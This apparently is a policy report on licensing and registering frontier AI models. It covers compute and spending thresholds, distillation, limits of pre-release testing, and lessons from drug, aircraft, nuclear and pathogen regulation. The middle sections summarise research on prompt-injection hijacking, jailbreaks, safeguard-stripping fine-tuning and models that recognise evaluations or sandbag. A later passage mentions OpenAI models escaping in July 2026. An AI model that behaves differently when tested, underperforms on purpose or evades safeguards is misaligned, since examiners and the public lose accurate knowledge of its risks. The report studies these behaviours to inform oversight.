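Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways to count the same training run. Alder used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main run and 10²⁵ for later training. If it also used 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training data and 5 × 10²⁴ on abandoned experiments, the total is between 9.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.21 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out repeated computation and discarded branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that such exclusions would let developers strategically omit large parts of their work. A statute can settle these questions, but two states could settle them differently and disagree about whether Alder One is a frontier model.

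Officials also could not check the figure from outside. When Epoch AI estimated computation from benchmark scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outsider estimated Alder One at 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be well below the threshold or twice that level. Regulators would need the developer's hardware records and its cloud company's bills.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime's threshold counts the computation a model uses after training. A model usually does better on hard problems when it has more time to reason, so a user can increase its abilities without further training. The paper concludes that thresholds are useful for identifying potentially powerful models but do not govern what happens afterward.

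### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Trigger | Example | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁶ FLOP in New York | The developer of an efficient or distilled model |
| Capability | Helping amateurs make a biological weapon | A developer that avoids running the test |
| Revenue | $500 million a year for New York's heavier duties | A well-funded lab with no product on sale |
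| Research spending | $1 billion a year on AI development | A small company that catches up cheaply |

The capability trigger comes closest to what legislators care about. The Center for Data Innovation recommends one that changes as models improve. But officials would need reliable test results to know whether the law applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would reward developers for not investigating their own models' dangers, although the public depends on those investigations. They prefer to cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

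Spending is probably the best trigger for a reporting duty. Companies already keep accounts, the figure changes less often than training methods, and the duty can cover everything a large developer does, including its small and unreleased models. Officials could then use capability tests to decide which models need closer attention. A spending trigger would still miss a company that spent $17 million to match last year's frontier, so a law aimed at biological weapons would need a separate duty for anyone who builds a model that can help make them.

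### Copies, descendants and combinations

Suppose the software firm behind the hospital scheduling product fine-tunes Alder One on hospital records, using 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an outside company is generally presumed to have made a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For Alder One, the threshold is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the firm would register nothing and Alder's entry would cover the fine-tuned copy. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes all count as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects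 few current modifications to reach the threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, typically with less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. A registry should therefore require a short filing from anyone who weakens safeguards or adds hazardous specialist data, regardless of the computation used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes another option, in which the original developer monitors how customers fine-tune its model, reports prohibited changes and cuts off those responsible. Alder could do this as long as it kept Alder One on its own servers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that EU law does not clearly define an AI model, which leaves it partly unclear who is responsible for modified models.

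Distillation, in which a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one called the teacher, is harder to handle. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. If Alder distilled Alder One with the same proportion of computation, the new model would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and fall far below the threshold. *Practical Principles* favors adding the teacher's computation, which would bring the total to 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder would then have to register the smaller model separately.

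An outside company that distilled Alder One would register its own model and name Alder One as the teacher. The company might not know how much computation Alder had used, but the registry would have that figure. The rule should cover only deliberate, large-scale use of a teacher's outputs. Otherwise it could apply to almost every new model, because so much of the text on the internet now comes from AI.

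If the outside company denied any connection, officials could compare the two models' answers. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives both models many random prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. If the agreement is within the normal range for unrelated models, the test is inconclusive. *Stemma* (2026) limits the possible answers so that differences in wording matter less, and it separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods. These tests don't need the suspect developer's cooperation, unlike Karnow's message tags, which worked only if the developer had built them in. The test results could support an investigation, but a regulator should seek further evidence before punishing anyone.

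Thresholds can also miss systems that combine several models. Suppose a start-up links 40 small models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and has them divide up a task. Their combined training compute is only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that dozens of small models are less dangerous together than one large one. They also describe a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons working with a weaker model that knows about them. The start-up should register the combined system, since it alone knows how the parts fit together. The developers of the individual models should keep their own entries. But neither a compute nor a spending threshold would cover the start-up, so its duty to register would have to depend on what the system can do.

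The foreign developer of an open-weight model is the obvious party to register it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says the EU's approach leaves the original developer with its duties unless it explicitly excludes the European market. If a Chinese developer ignored an American registry, the first American company to sell access to the model could register it instead. That company could report the model's size and test it, but would know little about its training data. Open weights make a model harder to recall, but they also let officials download it and examine it themselves. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. One of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

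If Alder uses a model only internally, it should still file an entry when training begins, or at the latest when employees start using the model. *Beyond Training* notes that the EU's AI Act has exceptions for internal use. Because there would be no customers to notice a missing entry, officials would depend on cloud records, inspections and employees willing to report violations. The entry should also describe how Alder uses the model. If the model trades on financial markets, for example, the risk depends partly on the other software and the staff involved.

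### What a test before release can establish

A test can show that Alder One can do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not show that it can't. The US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, demonstrated this in January 2025 with a study of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. The strongest attack in an existing test succeeded 11% of the time against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best new attack the institute's testers wrote succeeded 81% of the time. An examiner using only the original test would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

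The British institute has had similar results, and by December 2025 it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for requests related to biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to get around the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Neither model was secure, but the comparison is useful to a regulator because it shows how much effort an attacker would need.

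Most benchmarks also become too easy within years or even months, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes. The paper combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but some of the scores come from testers who ran the models with different supporting software. A license that depends on a fixed score would need a standard test setup and questions that are regularly replaced.

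Repeating a test can also change the result. In the hijacking study, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. Detecting rare failures takes a very large number of attempts. If Alder One passes 300 independent trials, an examiner can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. But if customers use it 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 still means 100 failures a day. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

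### Models that recognize tests

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made reliable testing before release harder.

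A model that recognizes a test may not change its behavior, but if it does, examiners could greatly underestimate its failure rate. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, examiners would measure a failure rate of 1%.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. In the British institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which did worse on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify the ones that did. A little training on the task restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An examiner could therefore measure a model's real ability, which is what matters more for a license, without being able to tell whether the model had been hiding anything.

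That method requires permission to train the model, which outside examiners often lack. Marks and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage from deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. A law that requires testing but lets the developer limit examiners to talking to the model would lose much of the benefit.

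### Staff, time and computing power

Testing may cost more in computing than in salaries. Suppose an examiner has Alder One attempt 50 long hacking tasks 300 times each, at $200 per attempt. That would cost $3 million. Testing 20 models a year this way would cost $60 million, compared with $26 million for the 26 specialists in the earlier example. An examiner could save money by giving the model less time to reason, but would then learn less about what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

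Secrecy limits outside checks on the examiners. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and asked developers to give the government access for up to 30 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider checks the result. The federation suggests having federally funded research centers assess the standard, because they have security clearances and take no money from AI companies. Their review would help catch mistakes without showing developers the questions.

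### How to find out whether the tests work

The most useful evidence would be a record of whether test results predict later incidents. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests in advance, including the data and measurements they will use, so they cannot report only favorable results. Examiners could also rate each model before release, and the registry could compare the ratings with incidents over the following year.

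Suppose examiners rate ten models as doubtful and ten as safe, and six of the doubtful models and one of the safe ones later cause a serious incident. If the ratings had no predictive value, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A few years of such results would give Congress far better evidence than the current debate does. A registry would produce this evidence more easily than a licensing regime, because a regulator that blocks doubtful models never learns whether they would have caused harm.

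Nobody can validate a test for epidemics this way, because even one epidemic would be too many. Researchers could instead train some models with hidden abilities, mix them with ordinary ones and see whether separate teams of examiners can identify the altered models. The British institute's results in 2025 suggest that examiners would miss some. If examiners came to identify nearly all of them, and separate teams also reached the same conclusions about real models, regulators would have good grounds for refusing a license because of a test result. Until then, regulators would do better to rely mainly on duties that don't require a trustworthy score, such as securing a model's weights, containing it during internal tests and reporting incidents.

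## What the record of regulators for drugs, aircraft, nuclear power and pathogens shows

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have spent decades working out what counts as a product and which tests to trust, and both sides of the debate over AI licensing cite their record. Supporters point to the safety of airliners and to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad while American officials kept it off the US market. Opponents point to medicines that reached patients years late and nuclear reactors that were never built.

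The best comparisons are four American programs. The FDA approves drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
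| What triggers oversight | Trials in people, then sale | A new or substantially changed design | Construction, then operation | Possession, use or transfer | No federal license law; bills would cover release or internal use |
| What the applicant must prove | Benefits outweigh risks, with evidence from controlled trials | The design meets detailed engineering rules | The plant will adequately protect the public | The laboratory is safe and secure, and its staff pass an FBI check | Not settled |
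| Who pays for the review | Companies and taxpayers | Mostly taxes on air travel | Applicants, by the hour | Taxpayers | Undecided; several plans would charge developers |
| How long it takes | About a year, after years of trials | Five to nine years for a new type | Two years for a recent construction permit | Up to five years in recent cases | Up to 30 days under Hassabis's plan |

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

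The FDA got its power over new drugs after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in 1937. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if officials raised no objection within 60 days, the manufacturer could generally go ahead.

The Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, thought the evidence was poor and worried about reports of nerve damage. She kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, and the FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of the American mothers had taken pills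 that Merrell gave to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

Congress then passed the 1962 law, which ended automatic approval, gave the FDA more control over trials and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that Congress drew the wrong lesson from thalidomide. The FDA had not rejected the drug when the harm came to light, and Cato sees no reason to doubt that the agency would eventually have approved it. Cato also cites two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the market. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a policy institute that often criticizes the technology industry, instead credits the FDA's "refusal to approve the drug".

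Cato is right about the sequence of events, and proof that thalidomide worked as a sedative would not have protected anyone. But Kelsey used the FDA's existing power to delay to keep the drug off the market before anyone at the agency knew about the birth defects. Her review is good evidence for requiring permission before sale, though it does little to support any particular test. Merrell also gave out pills without selling them, which shows the danger of rules that apply only to sale, such as a license required only for the release of an AI model.

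### Approving a harmful product or delaying a good one

A regulator that reviews products before sale can err by approving a harmful one or by delaying or rejecting a good one. Suppose companies submit 90 good new drugs and 10 harmful ones. Each good drug saves 100 lives a year, and each harmful one kills 1,000 people before officials withdraw it. A six-month review catches six of the harmful drugs, while an 18-month review catches nine.

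The longer review catches three more harmful drugs, which prevents 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 deaths. But it also delays the good drugs by another year, which causes 90 × 100 = 9,000 deaths, so the shorter review is better. If each harmful drug killed 5,000 people, the longer review would prevent 15,000 deaths and would be better.

Officials have a reason to favor the longer review in both cases. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. People who die while waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, because the public would hear about a wrongly approved model but not about the medical discovery that a delayed model might have made.

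The FDA has also approved harmful drugs. In 1999 it approved the painkiller Vioxx after a six-month review. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs

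In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, he compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the cost of losing effective ones.

Peltzman first built a statistical model that closely matched the number of new drugs companies had introduced before 1962. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an article critical of the agency, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year if the law had not changed. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16, about 25 fewer than predicted.

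The missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman also studied sales. If many drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective, doctors should have gradually stopped prescribing them, and their sales should have held up worse than those of later drugs. He found little difference. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports his conclusion that the law imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year, mostly in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He also found that it doubled the cost of developing a drug.

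Few people dispute that the number of new drugs fell sharply. A Cato Institute article gives similar figures, an average of 50 a year in the late 1950s and 17 in the late 1960s. The FDA's defenders replied that chemists had already made the easier discoveries. That explanation is incomplete, because the decline was steeper in the United States than in the rest of the world, but it means the law was probably not responsible for all 25 missing drugs.

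The sales test is the weakest part of the study. It assumes doctors could tell from their own patients whether a drug worked, but Congress had required controlled trials largely because doctors often couldn't. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and it eventually found that 1,051 of 3,443 products, many of which had sold for years, were not effective for their claimed uses. An average over a few ordinary years also gives little weight to a rare disaster, which is the main concern of people who want to license AI.

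Peltzman therefore showed that strict approval can do great harm, but not that the 1962 law did more harm than good. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, there was "no obvious way to decide" whether the FDA approved drugs too easily or rejected them too easily. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Officials sped up the process, but the vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of people. A licensing law for AI would need a similar fast route for, say, a model that finds security flaws that hackers are already exploiting.

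### Fees and deadlines

By the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of applications and too few reviewers. A 1992 law let it charge companies for reviews, and in return it agreed to meet deadlines. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a drug application with clinical data.

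Alder could afford such a fee, which is less than a quarter of 1% of its yearly revenue. But AI Now warns that the companies that pay the FDA's fees gain influence over the agency because it has to submit its budgets to them regularly. Deadlines may also affect decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator with 30 days to review each model would have good reason to track whether models approved just before the deadline caused more incidents than others.

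### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the FAA has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the agency's safety rules. Under one rule, a failure that could destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a plane for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and use those estimates to calculate the risk of such a failure. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the plane has two that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

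American airlines have an excellent safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Certification contributed to this, but so did pilot training, air traffic control and thorough accident investigations.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new plane, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to make certain findings on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of these employees. Good Morning America reported that critics said this created a conflict of interest.

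The 737 MAX was an update of a much older plane. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and did not check its reading against a second. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down after a bad sensor reading.

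The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and additional pilot training. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers had also overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Stephen Dickson, who then led the FAA, conceded that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken.

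Delegation is therefore a serious risk for any AI regulator that relies on the developers' own tests. The MAX also suggests a risk in any licensing law that exempts small changes to an approved model. If the developer decides which changes are small, it has an incentive to describe an important one as minor.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Its analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials allowed the plane to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. A power to halt dangerous products, like the emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act, protects people only if officials are willing to use it against an important company before they are certain the product is dangerous.

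### Nuclear power and the split of 1974

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made private nuclear power a national goal and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsibility for both promoting it and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Our History*, critics in the 1960s considered the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor design and plant location too weak. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the split, records that President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974 and that the two new agencies opened in January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and the other agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

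Separating the jobs did not prevent an accident. In March 1979 a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania let cooling water escape, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation got out. The NRC and the manufacturer knew that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody warned the operators in Pennsylvania. Afterward the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training, small equipment failures and emergency planning. No American commercial reactor has had a core melt since.

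Getting a license can take years and a great deal of money. NuScale sent the NRC a 12,000-page application for a small reactor, along with more than two million pages of supporting documents. The review took just under 42 months, which the NRC says was on schedule. World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports that the company spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor developing the information for its application. Some of that was design work NuScale would have needed anyway. The Department of Energy contributed more than $400 million to small reactors of this kind, according to its *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*.

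TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The NRC (2026) approved construction two years later, after a technical review of less than 18 months. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* says this was five months ahead of the original schedule. TerraPower still needs a separate license to operate the plant.

Licensing is only one cause of the shortage of new American reactors, which opponents of AI licensing sometimes blame on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Orders collapsed in the 1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but construction problems delayed them by about seven years and more than doubled their cost, to over $30 billion.

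### The nuclear changes of 2024 to 2026

Congress nevertheless decided that the NRC was too slow and expensive. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to lower licensing fees and simplify approvals for reactors at existing power plants, according to C3 News Magazine, which favors more nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to review new reactor applications within 18 months. Utility Dive reported at the time that permits could take 30 months or longer.

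The NRC has since changed much of its process. New rules called Part 53, which companies can use for any reactor design, took effect in April 2026. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed exemptions. The agency had been working on Part 53 since 2019 (Exchange Monitor, 2026). An AI regulator that took seven years to write rules for a new kind of model would probably finish long after developers had moved on to another.

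Other changes limit how long people can dispute an application and how much outside experts review. A rule completed in October should shorten most contested hearings to about a year, when earlier ones often took several (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the NRC announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new or important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The agency also published a 553-page proposal in the summer (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

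Some of these changes weaken the 1974 separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. The NRC (2026) now says its work includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power". Another NRC rule lets an applicant cite an earlier authorization by the Department of Energy or the military as evidence that a reactor design is safe. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, so the regulator can now rely partly on the promoter's judgment. The NRC still makes the final decision, and the applicant has to explain any changes to the design. No commercial plant has yet operated long enough under the new rules to show whether faster licensing is less safe.

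### Counting uranium and registering pathogens

Governments can track nuclear material partly because it can be weighed. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190, so it should have 510 left. If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure only 501, they have to explain a gap of nine kilograms, and the agency treats eight as roughly enough for a bomb. This method would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copied Alder One's weights would leave the originals in place.

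Pathogens are a closer comparison, since a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program covered 230 universities, companies, government laboratories and other organizations, and 8,902 people had permission to work with the listed agents. Although the program is nominally a registry, it works as a licensing system. Before a laboratory can acquire the agents, it must submit a list of the agents, staff and planned work, and officials must inspect the laboratory and issue a certificate. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and in 2024 the program barred 18 people.

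Most of this work runs smoothly. Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and approved 960 changes to existing registrations, about four for each organization. In 2025 they took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report, according to another document from the Federal Select Agent Program. New applicants can wait much longer. One of the seven applications that officials approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

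Laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases in 2024, and none of the releases made anybody ill. The program also says its regulated laboratories have had no worker deaths and caused no outbreaks since 2003. Its definition of a release includes any worker exposure and any escape from the main containment equipment, even if nobody gets sick, so officials hear about many small failures before a serious one. A similar rule for AI would have required a report of the OpenAI models' escape in July 2026, whatever damage they did.

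The registry has also missed serious problems. In 2015 the Defense Department learned that an Army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade, in samples that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. A review identified 86 laboratories that had received it. The Army laboratory was registered and had been under federal oversight for years, but a private laboratory in Maryland found the live bacteria. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by checking that Alder had followed its procedure for removing a dangerous ability, but not that the procedure worked.

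Some dangerous samples were never in the registry. In 2014 a government scientist found old vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has counted at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at places not registered to hold them. The rules can also exempt dangerous agents. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died after infection with a weakened strain of plague that was exempt because experts considered it harmless. An inherited condition probably made him vulnerable to it. A compute threshold could likewise exempt a small but dangerous model.

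### How closely frontier AI resembles each case

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | Pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Measured outcomes in trials | Numerical limits on failure | Detailed rules, strongest for water-cooled designs | A list of agents and graded safety levels | Few, and still changing |
| Ease of copying | Needs a laboratory or factory | Very hard | Very hard | Easy for a trained person with a sample | Very easy for anyone with the weights |
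| Speed of change | The molecule stays the same | Designs last for decades | Designs last for decades | Officials review the list every two years | New versions every few months |
| Number of producers | Hundreds | Two dominate large airliners | A few dozen designers | 230 registered organizations | About five frontier labs |
| Range of uses | Particular diseases | Transport | Mostly electricity | Research, diagnosis and vaccines | Almost any work with information |

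Of the four fields, aviation is closest to frontier AI in its number of producers. A regulator can get to know five companies well, but it also comes to depend on them for expertise, as the FAA did on Boeing. Pathogens are closest in how easily people can copy them, which is a reason to regulate possession and security rather than only sale.

None of the four technologies changes nearly as fast as AI. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, then after a 3.5-year review like NuScale's they would use about 280 times as much computation as the model under review (5³·⁵ ≈ 280). Even after an 18-month review, they would use about 11 times as much. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks, with much less evidence than the NRC or the FDA has.

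The FAA's way of calculating failure rates doesn't transfer well to AI either. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two sensors because they understand the parts and can keep their failures independent. Nobody can yet divide Alder One into parts with known failure rates, and running a second copy as a check helps little if both copies make the same mistake.

Advanced AI models have so many uses that a general safety certificate is hard to justify. The FDA compares a drug's benefits with its risks for a particular disease. Doctors often prescribe the drug for other conditions, but they have training and can lose their licenses. The public can use a chatbot for nearly anything without going through a licensed professional. A narrow license is easier to justify, because an examiner testing only whether Alder One helps people make biological weapons doesn't need to evaluate its legal advice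 or poetry.

### What AI writers take from these agencies

AI Now brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss whether AI needed its own FDA. Its study doesn't endorse or reject a new agency, but it finds that the FDA's approach suits AI applications better than the base models underneath them, because nobody can list all the uses of a base model in advance. For those models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread from one institution to another. AI Now would still require developers to document their base models, including the training data.

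The study's best argument for approval before sale is that it gives companies strong reasons to cooperate. A drug company can't earn anything from a new drug without the FDA's permission, and it will need permission again for the next one. The FDA loses much of this influence once a drug is on sale. An AI regulator with the power to approve models would have at least as much influence as the FDA, because frontier labs release new versions several times a year.

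AI Now also thinks that much of what scientists know about drugs comes from the trials companies had to run to get approval. It wants AI developers to prove both that their systems are safe and that they work. Requiring proof that a system works makes sense for a tool that a hospital or employer uses on other people, who often cannot judge or refuse it. It makes less sense as a condition for releasing a general-purpose model, because customers can try the model on their own work and stop paying if it doesn't help.

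Other writers draw firmer conclusions. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for regulating foundation models themselves, including oversight from early design to monitoring after release. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues for such an agency on the grounds that voluntary commitments have failed. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation".

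Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a major history of the FDA, is more cautious about applying its model to AI than many people who cite his book. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell warn that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies share responsibility for the result. They think better tests and experience with other rules could make approval more workable. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier models but recommends several preparations first.

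*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, points out that licenses are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensing is therefore a normal legal tool, but its use in those industries does not show that it would work for AI. Regulators there had tests or engineering rules they could enforce, and most of the industries began with much weaker ones than they have now.

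### Old agencies with new powers

Congress has usually responded to disasters by giving existing agencies more power, as it did with the FDA in 1938 and 1962. After the 737 MAX crashes, it passed a law in 2020 that tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. The law did not create a new regulator or stop the FAA from delegating work to these employees.

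The pathogen program shows that two existing departments can share a difficult job. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it together, and in 2024 they jointly oversaw 50 of the 230 organizations. Some laboratories can choose which agency is their main contact. This could encourage them to seek the more lenient regulator, as American lenders did before 2008, but the two agencies work closely and share one national database. Agencies that shared responsibility for frontier AI would need similar arrangements.

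The NRC is the best precedent for a new agency. Congress created it because the old commission had a conflict of interest, which extra powers would not have removed. Congress also created a new agency for aviation in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. That agency, now the FAA, took over aircraft certification, which the Commerce Department had begun in 1927. It also had to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress changed that part of its mandate after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

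An AI regulator in the Commerce Department would start with the same conflict. The department's main job is to help American business, and it runs a program to promote exports of American AI. Congress could protect a regulator housed there by, for instance, giving it a separate budget, barring it from promoting AI and requiring it to publish any decision in which its managers overrule its technical staff.

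## Government approval of AI models in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to force two AI models off the market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order stating that it did not authorize any mandatory licensing of such models. Congress had created no AI regulator and passed no licensing law. Supporters and opponents of a new agency disagree about what this episode means. Refusing to create an agency might prevent licensing or only leave it to officials who have no statute written for the purpose.

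### The order of June 2

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which mostly concerns the defense of government computers. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers new models. Models that hack well enough in a classified National Security Agency test become "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for them. Under it, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access.

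The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. The test measures only hacking, so Alder One's help toward a biological weapon would not count.

Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so it is not a promise that the government won't license new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded in July that the order stopped short of licensing, and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

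### Eighteen days of export controls

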